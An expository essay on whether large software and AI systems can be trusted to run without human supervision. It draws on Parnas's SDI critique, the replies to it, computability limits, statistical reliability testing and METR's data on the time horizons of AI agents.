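# Can machines be trusted to run unsupervised when large software systems cannot be fully specified or verified?

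## The argument that unreliable software needs human supervision

Software drives metro trains, paces hearts and steers taxis through city traffic, often with no operator watching, yet nearly every large program contains mistakes that its makers have not found. Engineers have argued since at least the 1980s about whether such software needs human supervision. One side holds that a program nobody can fully describe or check needs a person standing by to correct it. They think artificial intelligence (AI) needs this even more, because much of its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. The other side points to the machines that already run alone and doubts that a person would add much.

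Some of the disagreement comes from using terms such as "specification" and "bug" imprecisely. A specification states what a system must and must not do. Suppose a company orders a routine for sorting lists of numbers and specifies only that the output must be in order. That is, if the output is x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, then xᵢ ≤ xⱼ whenever i < j. A programmer could deliver a routine that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no pair of items in the wrong order, so the routine meets the specification for every input. A bug is a place where a program departs from its specification, so this routine has no bugs even though it is useless.

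The routine would pass verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification, either by testing or by formal proof (a machine-checked mathematical demonstration). Validation, which means checking that the specification itself describes what people need, would catch the problem. The company can fix its specification by also requiring that the output contain exactly the items of the input, each the same number of times. That rules out the empty list, but it doesn't settle what the routine should do with a list too long for the computer's memory, or with an entry that is not a number. Situations like these, which a specification leaves out or covers in a way its writers would not want, are called specification gaps. They arise even in sorting, which is about the best understood task in computing. For a task like "drive sensibly through a city", nobody knows what added requirement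 would complete the specification.

"Supervision" also needs a careful definition. A machine runs unsupervised when no person watches in real time with the duty and the means to step in. By that definition, a person supervises a machine by approving each action before the machine takes it, or by monitoring it live and stepping in when something looks wrong. Reviewing the records afterwards is not supervision, and neither is helping from a remote desk when the machine sends a request. Remote help is excluded because a machine that calls for help only when its software detects trouble gets no help with the errors its software misses, which are the errors in dispute.

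Engineers who remove human supervision usually rely instead on an operating domain and a safe state. The operating domain is the stated set of conditions (places, weather, inputs, tasks) for which they built the system. A safe state is a condition, such as a stopped train, that the system can enter without causing further harm when something goes wrong. Some systems have no safe state within reach, such as an aircraft at altitude, which cannot simply stop.

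### Parnas and the missile shield

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"), was to be a software-controlled network of sensors and weapons that would detect a missile attack, tell warheads from decoys and shoot the warheads down. David Parnas, a software engineer who had spent more than eight years working on real-time programs for military aircraft, sat on the panel advising on this software until he resigned on 28 June 1985. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight short essays he submitted with his resignation, which are still the fullest early statement of why one might refuse to trust a large program.

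He begins with the question of why other engineers do better. A bridge or an amplifier is a continuous system: within its normal range, a small change in what goes in makes a correspondingly small change in what comes out. So an engineer who has tested a beam at two loads can say something about the loads between them. (Strictly, continuity alone does not license this. The engineer also needs a limit on how steeply the output can change. If the output moves by at most L for each unit of input, and the tests lie d apart, then any untested input within the tested range is within d/2 of a test, and its output can differ from that test's output by at most Ld/2.)

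Programs offer no such limit. A sixteen-bit counter can store 32,767 correctly and turn the next number into −32,768, and a test at 32,000 would not reveal the problem. Computer chips also jump between discrete states, but they mostly work. Parnas attributed this to repetition, because manufacturers build a chip from many copies of a few small circuits and can test each kind of circuit exhaustively. Software has vastly more states than the irregular parts of a chip, and hardly any repetition. He called this difference fundamental and did not expect improvements in technology to remove it.

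On his account, software comes to work through trial and error. Programmers do not expect a program to be right the first time, and they spend at least as long testing and correcting it as writing it. Companies release it when the rate of new errors has fallen to a level that managers will accept, although this falls far short of showing that it is correct. Users then find more errors and work around them until the next version.

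A missile shield would have prevented nearly every part of this process. Parnas listed six features of the proposed system and drew a consequence from each.

| Feature of the proposed system | What Parnas concluded |
|---|---|
| Nobody can know the flight characteristics of targets and decoys before the battle | The programmers must build in assumptions about enemy weapons, and wrong ones will produce subtle but fatal errors |
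| Nobody can predict which computers, sensors and links will survive or how they will behave | The known methods for coping with partial failure do not apply |
| No realistic test is possible before use | No knowledgeable person would have much faith in the system |
| The period of service is too short for people to intervene or to repair the program | The system loses the field corrections through which software becomes reliable |
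| Deadlines are absolute, and the workload has no predictable worst case | Nobody can work out in advance a schedule that meets the deadlines |
| Many sensors and weapons, each with large software of its own, will keep changing | Difficulty grows with size, with the number of separately changing parts and with the connections between them |

The second row rests on an observation that is still relevant after SDI. Parnas had seen software carry on through partial failure only where engineers could predict the likely failures from past history, component failures were rare and statistically independent, the system had spare capacity, and it could miss a deadline without lasting damage. Independence matters greatly. If each of two computers fails independently once in a thousand missions, both fail together once in a million. If they run the same faulty program, both may fail together once in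 a thousand missions, in which case the spare adds no protection. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several copies or components fail at once because they share a flaw.

Parnas gave several reasons why proof could not take the place of testing. He argued that nobody can rely on a long, complex proof that only its author has read, and that no technique could prove a program correct when unknown pieces of hardware might fail. The most practical methods of proof also applied only to programs that do one thing at a time. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines that did tidy mathematical jobs, though later projects have verified programs many times longer. His objection about specifications has held up better. A proof compares a program with a written specification, and no trustworthy specification existed for SDI. Even if someone had written one, nobody could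 have proved that a program satisfying it would do what the country wanted.

He had learned first-hand how hard it is to specify software. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to rebuild one of the Navy's real-time programs using the best academic methods, so that they could compare the two versions. They expected the work to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. One lesson was that engineers find it easy to settle requirements in advance only when they have built a similar system before. Otherwise they often can't decide until they have a version to try out.

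Parnas advised the country not to count on the antimissile system at all, rather than to have people supervise it. He told Charles Mohr, who covered his resignation for the New York Times, that an attack might last only thirty minutes (Mohr (1985), in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*), and nobody could do much in that time. The human help he thought the system would most lack was from programmers. He describes the Navy flying them out to ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. But a machine that programmers repair between uses may still run unsupervised. His argument would support having a person watch the machine only with the further claim, which he did not make, that the watcher would notice the error and could act in time.

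### The replies

The SDI office replied first. Commander James Offutt, its deputy director for battle management, told Mohr it was "probably true" that current techniques would not produce reliable programs. He thought research could find better techniques and that computer simulation could provide realistic tests.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research and the inventor of the programming language Lisp, went further. The central claim of *Computing for SDI* (1985), a file of working drafts in his papers at Stanford, is that no law of computer science rules out making programs reliable when nobody can test them under wartime conditions. The file is dated 28 July, carries the addresses of Senator John Warner and Representative William Dickinson, and has no signature. The first draft uses "I" and later ones use "we". The finished letter (McCarthy, 1985), dated 31 July, uses "I" and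 has only McCarthy's name at its foot, so it gives one man's opinion. In September he explained, in a statement for the online digest RISKS, that he had written to three members of Congress at the suggestion of Robert Jastrow, a scientist who defended SDI.

McCarthy's main example was the telephone system. AT&T had switched the country to electronic exchanges with a program that, according to his letter, had 50 million lines and 14,000 interconnections, compared with 6 to 10 million instructions and about 4,500 interconnections for SDI. He wrote that it worked from the start, though nobody had tested it "in battle". Drafts from three days earlier put the AT&T program at about 10 million instructions, and he gave no source for either figure. The example does show that size alone does not prevent a program from working, though some of SDI's critics had talked as if it did. It is a weaker answer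 to Parnas's table, because telephone engineers knew the equipment at both ends of the line, a caller who lost a connection could dial again, and a programmer could correct the software the following week.

Martin Moore, a software analyst, set out a better case in *RISKS-1.2* (1985), an issue of the digest that Peter Neumann moderated. He had written most of the central computer's software for the Cape Canaveral system that destroys rockets when they stray towards populated areas. A full test would mean blowing up a rocket on purpose. A missed command could kill thousands, and a false one could destroy a space shuttle. Even so, Moore judged the risk of failure acceptably low, though he did not call it zero. Half of Parnas's difficulty was an enemy trying to confuse the computer, and Moore's system did not face one.

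Parnas replied to McCarthy in the same issue that he had never said nobody could write and debug such a program. He had made a weaker and, he thought, safer claim that nobody could *know* that the program met its specification, or that the specification was the right one. McCarthy's point that no principle forbids success does not refute this claim. Even if the SDI programmers had produced a flawless program by skill and luck, the generals could not have told it from a flawed one.

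Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day in August 1985 with the panel that Parnas had left, reported in *RISKS-1.2* that its members accepted Parnas's assessment of the software as the planners had conceived it. They hoped to change the problem by letting the needs of the software shape the weapons and by treating reliability as something they could trade off. The Eastport Study Group, which reported that December, accordingly recommended developing the battle software and the architecture of the whole system together. But in May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research arm of Congress, concluded that there was a significant probability of catastrophic failure through software, according to the Heritage Foundation, which disputed the finding in *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*.

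McCarthy saw that the argument needed numbers. In a draft statement of December 1985, he proposed measuring what share of failures, delays and cost overruns in earlier large systems came from software and what share from hardware. He expected the comparison to favor software, but admitted that he had found no sign of such a survey and that his own impression came from reading newspapers.

Twenty years later, Mark Halpern (2005) gave the most thorough defence of software as a material in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*. Halpern had programmed for close to fifty years and thought Parnas had it backwards. He argued that software never wears out, that engineers can test it without damaging it, and that it always gives the same output for the same input under the same conditions. He thought programs were full of bugs because customers would not pay for better ones, and guessed that a thoroughly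 debugged copy of Microsoft Word would cost nearer $2,000 than the $200 he had paid. A government defending its cities, he believed, could pay for software that was virtually free of bugs.

This defence has some merit, and Parnas had himself complained that industry ignored good methods it already had. But the defence depends on Halpern's definition of dependability as "consistency in reacting to given inputs", which does not include guessing what the user wants. By that definition, the sorting routine that always returns an empty list is perfectly dependable. Halpern addresses bugs but not gaps in the specification. Spending more helps less with those gaps, because a buyer can pay to have known requirements checked but cannot ensure that every requirement has been thought of. Current AI is also less consistent, because developers commonly run language models so that they pick each word partly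 at random, and the same request can then produce a sound answer one time and a bad one the next.

### The capability-reliability gap

The current worry is about systems that can clearly do a job but cannot yet be relied on to do it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) call this the "capability-reliability gap" in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their main example is the self-driving car. Better technology let cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the technology. A similar loop took only hours for AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It took more than two decades for the cars because a crash does more harm than a lost game, so each round could go only a little further than the last.

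They see the same gap as a major barrier for AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. Part of the reason is that errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99 times in 100 will complete a 100-step task without error only about 37 times in 100, if the errors are independent and nothing corrects them. Agents do correct some of their own mistakes, so this estimate is pessimistic. One common measure of agents, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes half the time, so even an agent with a very long horizon fails half the tasks of that length. The gap also changes over time, and readers cannot tell from a 2025 essay how wide it is for later agents.

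Narayanan and Kapoor also describe failures that Parnas would have recognised. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis. It looked accurate in the company's own validation, but that validation did not resemble the tool's use on the wards, where it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the tool depended partly on doctors having already noticed what it was meant to predict.

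Parnas, however, argued that the structure of programs limits what anyone can know about them before first use, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor describe a shortfall in performance that experience can reduce, slowly and at some expense. Discreteness is also no longer the main problem. The neural networks behind current AI consist largely of continuous functions, but they can still behave unexpectedly. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that rates an object as a pedestrian with 83% probability in one video frame and 26% in the next, though a person could not tell the frames apart. In the terms used for the beam, L exists but is far too large to help.

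Narayanan and Kapoor also reach different practical conclusions. They want people to keep control, but they give human approval of every action only a small role, because they expect it to become a formality or systems that require it to lose out to less safe competitors that don't. They put more weight on live monitoring, audits, automatic cut-outs, narrow access rights and reversible actions. Several of these measures don't require a person to watch the system.

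### The argument in premises

Put together from these sources, the case for supervision runs as follows.

1. For a large system doing open-ended work, nobody can write a specification without gaps.
2. Even where the specification is right, neither testing nor proof can show that the whole system meets it.
3. Such a system will therefore sometimes act wrongly in service, and nobody can list the occasions beforehand.
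4. Some of the wrong actions will do serious harm unless something stops them.
5. A person with the duty and the means to step in would stop enough of them to be worth having, and no automatic safeguard would do as well.
6. AI systems are large systems doing open-ended work.

Therefore AI systems should run only under supervision.

Premise 3 does not strictly follow from what precedes it, because a program that nobody can show to be correct may still be correct, or may have faults that no input ever triggers. McCarthy (1987) made this point about SDI in a letter from a file dated March 1987, arguing that the bugs left after good testing would be unlikely to appear in a single attack. Long experience with large programs does support premise 3, but more strongly for some programs than for others.

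Burton and colleagues supply an argument for premise 5. As long as a car has a driver, its makers can leave unusual situations to the driver's judgement. Without a driver, they must specify what the car should do in every situation, including those in which it cannot reach a safe state. On this account, removing the supervisor enlarges the specification gap as well as removing a safeguard against it. It does not follow that drivers handle unusual situations well. Premise 5 is a claim about human performance, and only observation of humans can support it.

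The counterargument is that this reasoning would also rule out systems already in use. Driverless metros, implanted heart devices and robotaxis run with no operator, although nobody has proved all of their software correct against a complete specification. If premises 1 to 5 were enough to require a supervisor, every driverless train would need one. Regulators and passengers have decided otherwise, so some part of the argument must be overstated.

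A defender will reply that a metro line is not open-ended work. The line is fenced, braking puts the train into a safe state, and the engineers have decades of experience with similar systems. This is a good reply, and Parnas's remarks on experience and partial failure already contain most of it, but it changes the conclusion. A system now needs supervision only until its makers have narrowed its operating domain, found a safe state and built up experience, whether or not it uses AI. Burton and colleagues describe car makers narrowing the domain by keeping to certain motorways or mapped districts, and they note that the car does less as a result. The domain is harder to limit for an AI agent at work in a company's computers. Anyone can stop the agent, but stopping it does not bring back a file it has deleted, so "stopped" counts as a safe state only if somebody made the earlier actions reversible.

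### Two standards

Much of the disagreement persists because the parties judge machines by two different standards. Parnas asks whether anyone can establish, before relying on a machine, that it is correct and that "correct" means the right thing. The other standard is whether the work goes better without a supervisor than with one. McCarthy applied this second standard when he wrote, in his drafts and in his 1987 letter, that a deterrent need not be perfect. In the letter he added that no strategy offers perfect safety. Halpern eventually applies it too. He first promises virtually perfect software, but in the end he asks only for a defence good enough to deter a rational enemy, with a reasonable chance of stopping an irrational one.

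A machine that nobody has fully specified or proved correct can still do less harm without a supervisor than with one. Let p be the chance that the machine, left alone, does something harmful in a given hour. Let c be the share of those cases in which a supervisor steps in successfully, and s the chance per hour that the supervisor causes harm by stepping in wrongly. The supervised system then does harm at a rate of about p(1 − c) + s, so supervision reduces harm only if pc is greater than s. In an invented example, p is 10 in 100,000, c is one half and s is 2 in 100,000, so supervision lowers the rate of harm from 10 to 7 per 100,000 hours. If engineers then improve the machine until p is 1 in 100,000, while c and s stay the same, supervision raises the rate from 1 to 2.5.

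But the comparison requires a track record, which some systems cannot have. A missile shield could not be tested in hundreds of nuclear wars, so its defenders had to rely on simulation and expert judgement. Parnas's objection is strongest in such cases and much weaker for a train that runs every four minutes. Even a good record can obscure the risk of simultaneous failures, because it averages over failures as if they happened one at a time. Unlike a thousand human drivers, a thousand cars running the same program might all make the same mistake on the same morning.

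## What mathematics says about testing and proof

Premise 2 of the argument for supervision is that neither testing nor proof can show that a whole large system meets its specification. Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation, is too narrow to prove this premise in general, though it can appear to do so. Statistics supports the premise better, at least for systems that are required to fail extremely rarely.

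### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly determine, in finite time for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what a program does with its inputs. Putting every list in order is a behavioural property, but having fewer than 100 lines is not. A behavioural property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

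The proof starts from the halting problem, the task of telling whether a given program will halt on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing had already shown that no procedure solves this for all programs. If one did, a programmer could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would halt when given its own text. D would then run forever if the answer was yes and halt if it was no. When given its own text, D would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is impossible.

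Now suppose someone has a checker for a behavioural property P, such as "sorts correctly". A program that runs forever on every input presumably lacks P. (If it has P, the same argument works with "lacks P" in place of P.) Because P is non-trivial, some program G has it. Take any program M and any input x, and write a new program N that does the following with its own input y:

1. Run M on x and throw away the result.
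2. Run G on y and return the result.

If M halts on x, then N always reaches the second step and behaves exactly like G, so it has P. If M never halts on x, then N runs forever on every input, so it lacks P. The checker's answer about N would therefore show whether M halts on x. No general procedure can determine that, so the checker cannot exist.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program. An engineer can still prove that a particular sorting routine sorts, or write programs in a restricted style that makes proof easier, for example by giving every loop a maximum number of repetitions. A checking tool may also report "don't know", and a cautious company can refuse to run any program that gets this result. The company will lose some good programs, but it won't run a bad one by mistake. It can also ask the programmer to supply a proof with the program, because checking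 a finished proof is mechanical even when finding one is not.

Rice's theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a fixed number of possible states, so a program running on it without outside input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. An engineer could in principle find out which it does by waiting, but this is impractical because even a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. Similarly, a neural network of fixed size does a fixed amount of calculation for each output and always finishes. It is hard to verify because it is large and lacks a good specification, not because the problem is undecidable. Rice's theorem becomes relevant again when an AI agent writes and runs its own programs.

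A person who inspects programs by any definite method faces the same limit as a machine, so these results do not favour human supervisors.

### From every input to a sample

The simplest alternative to proof is to test every possible input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers, such as a division routine, has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A billion computers that each checked a billion pairs a second would need about 11 trillion years to test them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. A control program is even harder to test exhaustively, because its response can depend on the whole sequence of inputs since it was switched on.

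If testers know that a program treats large groups of inputs alike, they can test one member of each group. But they can know this only by reasoning about the code, which is already a partial proof. Without that reasoning, they have to test a sample of inputs.

Testing a sample of inputs cannot show that a program has no bugs, but it can show that the bugs rarely cause failures, which is usually what people want to know. If a division routine gives a wrong answer for one pair of numbers in 3.4 × 10³⁸, random testing will almost certainly never find it. An enemy who searches for the bad pair might, which is one reason the missile shield Parnas wrote about was a harder case than most. The useful question is therefore how low a failure rate a given amount of testing can establish.

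### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). The larger λ is, the more surprising a failure-free run becomes. The rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance is the solution of

e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

By the rule of three, n failure-free hours give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the hourly failure rate. After 3,000 hours without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once per 1,000 hours on average. The 95% describes the method, in that a system worse than the bound would fail at least once in more than 95% of such trials. The rule also works with miles or completed tasks in place of hours. It requires that test conditions match those of service and that somebody notice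 every failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, or one in a billion hours. They point out that this is not unreasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has several critical systems. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. The requirement as they quote it excludes software faults, so regulators did not ask anyone to show this for software.

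Road deaths are a much easier case. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by this rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about twelve and a half years. If the cars caused one death, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles, because the multiplier for one failure is 4.74 instead of 3. These distances are long for a test programme, but a large commercial robotaxi fleet can cover them.

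The two cases differ because the machine has to meet a different standard in each. At 25 miles an hour, the American road death rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 270 times the airliner target. The standard is lower still where people do a job badly. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, in which a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients because human surgeons fail fairly often.

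### Why more ingenious testing does not reach 10⁻⁹

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, looked for ways around these waiting times and found none. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), they call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours. Running many copies at once saves time, but not enough. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours, so even 10,000 copies would take 114 years, on average, to produce one failure.

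Another method is to extrapolate from the record of debugging. Programmers run a program until it fails, fix the bug and run it again, and a statistician projects the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data for six programs. One of them failed on 98% of its inputs after programmers had removed the first bug, and on less than 0.1% after they had removed six. The logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly in a straight line as bugs were removed. If the line continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target for a ten-hour flight at ten inputs a second, and finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years. The quickest of the six programs would need 45,000 years for its last bug. These estimates are generous because they assume the line stays straight far beyond the data, and nobody knows whether it does.

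Some bugs cause failures much more often than others, and testers tend to find those first. The bugs that remain are harder to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini show this with a military command system. After 40 failures, it had run for 6,380 units of test time, and its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th failure, the testers had used nearly twelve times as much test time, but the estimate had grown less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

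Engineers can also add redundancy by having several teams write separate versions of the program, which vote on each output. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. If the versions fail independently, the system fails in about 3 × (10⁻⁶)² of runs, or 3 in a trillion. At one run a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures an hour. Under this assumption, engineers can measure each version's failure rate by testing and use it to calculate the system's rate.

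But the calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can test whether they are independent enough for an airliner. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Independence then implies that a given pair will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If a shared flaw actually makes them fail together once in 10 million hours, 100 years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers would credit the system with hundreds of times its true reliability. Experiments can still reveal dependence when joint failures are more common.

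This difficulty remains when a human supervises the machine. If supervisors stop nine errors in ten, the machine can fail at a rate of nearly 10⁻⁸ per hour, and testing it takes about 300 million hours instead of 3 billion. But the rate at which supervisors cause harm by stepping in wrongly (s in the earlier formula) must then be well below 10⁻⁹, and showing this would take billions of hours of watching supervisors. So anyone who rejects an unsupervised machine because nobody has demonstrated a rate of 10⁻⁹ should reject a supervised one for the same reason.

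### What prior evidence can add

Engineers judge a new aircraft by its test hours, but also by what they know about who built it, the methods used and how earlier designs performed. Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much this background knowledge can contribute, using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and revises it as evidence comes in.

They describe the observer's belief about the failure rate with two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer's probability that the system will survive another t hours is

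R(t) = ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a.

For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the system, a = 1 and b = 0, which gives R(t) = t₀/(t₀ + t). This equals one half when t = t₀, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An even chance of running for another billion hours would require a billion hours of observation without a failure.

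If a stays at 1 but the observer begins with some confidence, the system has an even chance of surviving another b + t₀ hours. The prior belief counts as though the observer had already watched b hours of perfect running. An observer who wants an even chance of a million hours, but can test for only 1,000, must begin with a belief equivalent to 999,000 hours of perfect running. Nearly all of the final confidence comes from that initial belief, so the argument is only as good as the reasons for holding it.

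The reasons might come from a company's record. If its methods have succeeded in all n of its earlier projects, and the observer knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance that the next one will fail is still one in twelve. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are.

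Proof can supply a stronger reason for confidence, since it might persuade an observer that the program has no dangerous bugs at all. Littlewood and Strigini cautioned that the people or tools that produce a proof can make mistakes, and a wrong proof gives no information about how often the program fails. More fundamentally, a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. They expected better techniques to reduce mistakes in proofs but not to remove this possible mismatch. They thought proof might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though in 1993 they believed it had not yet done so for any.

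Proof and testing together can support a stronger claim than testing alone. Suppose engineers have tested a program for 300,000 hours, which 34 copies can do in a year. On that evidence, they assume that if the program has dangerous bugs, it fails at most once in 100,000 hours. Suppose a proof also makes them 99% sure it has no such bugs. The chance of a dangerous failure in a given hour is then at most 0.01 × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁷, a hundred times lower than testing alone could show. To reach 10⁻⁹, they would need to be 99.99% sure of the proof and everything it assumes. By the formula for a company's record, a track record could justify that much confidence only after nearly 10,000 successful proofs in a row.

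Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to show that a product meets the highest targets. Very long use of many copies has shown that some products do meet such targets. It is difficult to know beforehand whether a product will meet them, as Parnas had also argued against McCarthy.

### Updates and new surroundings

Test hours are evidence about a particular program in particular conditions. Changing the program may change λ, so the old hours no longer bound it. Even a small edit can have a large effect, because programs lack the continuity that lets an engineer reason from one beam to a slightly thicker one. Littlewood and Strigini noted that most models of debugging assume every fix works, although a bad fix can introduce a new fault and there is no limit to how much worse it can make the program. They saw no way to become confident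 in a fix from operational evidence alone except to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini report that the Bell switches in the telephone system McCarthy admired had met a requirement of no more than three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990. The fault was in an update that AT&T had installed a few weeks before, and the failure spread from switch to switch because they all ran the same code.

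Changed surroundings can have the same effect without anyone touching the program. Suppose a driverless car makes a dangerous error once in every 1,000 hours of driving in snow, and never otherwise. In a city where it drives in snow for one hour in 100,000, it makes such an error once in 100 million hours. If its owners move it to a city where it drives in snow for one hour in 50, it makes one every 50,000 hours, or 2,000 times as often. A long safe record in the first city would not have revealed this risk. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert reliability in one environment into reliability in another, because nobody could say what makes an environment stressful for software, as load does for a bridge.

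Some evidence can survive an update. If engineers can prove that a change to the seat-heating software cannot affect the brakes, the evidence about the brakes still holds. When a proof does need revising, a computer can check the new version in far less time than it takes to repeat years of driving. Changes are harder to isolate when a company replaces the AI model behind an agent. Retraining can alter all of the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and engineers cannot tell from those numbers which tasks the change will affect.

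### Predicting the reliability of AI agents

For AI agents, the practical question is more often whether an agent that succeeds half the time on long tasks can succeed 99% or 99.9% of the time on shorter ones than whether it can keep failures to one in a billion hours. The main data come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI agents attempt the same tasks. They then fitted a curve relating an agent's success rate to task length, measured by the time people needed. An agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which its curve gives those success rates. The agent usually works several times faster than people do.

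Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that a very simple model fitted the data about as well. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. This is a constant hazard rate, and it is what one would expect if a task consisted of many small steps and a failure at any one of them ruined the whole. The chance of completing a task of length t is then 0.5^(t/T₅₀), where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Solving for the length at which the agent succeeds with probability p gives

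T_p = T₅₀ × ln(p)/ln(0.5).

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours, a 99% horizon of 14 minutes and a 99.9% horizon of 83 seconds. If the model is right, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two working days is 99.9% reliable only on tasks that take a person a minute or so.

The 80% prediction is the easiest to check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which a constant hazard rate predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured figure was 15, which Ord considered within the margin of error. METR's reported figures for two later models fall further short. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, against a predicted 93. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, against a predicted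 5.2. Individual estimates are noisy, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its 2026 task suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Still, all three models did worse at 80% than a constant hazard rate predicts.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant hazard rate and accepted a new analysis that used the Weibull curve. On this curve, the chance of success on a task of length t is e^(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the timescale and k determines how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, and usually about 0.6. Ord concluded that agents are less likely to fail later in a task than at the start.

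That conclusion does not follow from the curve, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the failure rate is constant at 0.1 per hour for half of the tasks and 2 per hour for the other half. The average success rate is then 52% on one-hour tasks and 42% on two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate would have brought it down to 27%. The hazard appears to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026) proved more generally, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, that however precisely such a curve is measured, the hazard within each task could still be rising. Running the same task repeatedly can help to separate the explanations. METR's data certainly contain a mixture of easy and hard tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed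 on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

If an agent's failure rate rises during a task, its employer can reduce failures by splitting long jobs into short ones and having somebody check the work in between. If the agent can't do some tasks at all, the employer does better to identify those tasks and give them to somebody else.

Neither explanation makes it safe to extrapolate to 99.9%. The calculation below assumes an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. It compares Ord's first model with the Weibull curve and with the log-logistic curve that METR uses, both drawn through those two points.

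| Success rate | Constant hazard | METR's type of curve | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | 3 h 6 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 4 min | 2 min |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 16 seconds | 4 seconds |

The last two curves agree exactly on everything measured here but differ almost fourfold at 99.9%. The gap can be much larger when each curve is fitted to a full set of results. Ord reports a case in which the Weibull curve's estimate of the 99% horizon was one-twentieth of the other curve's. Both curves fit METR's data almost equally well, so the data give little reason to prefer either.

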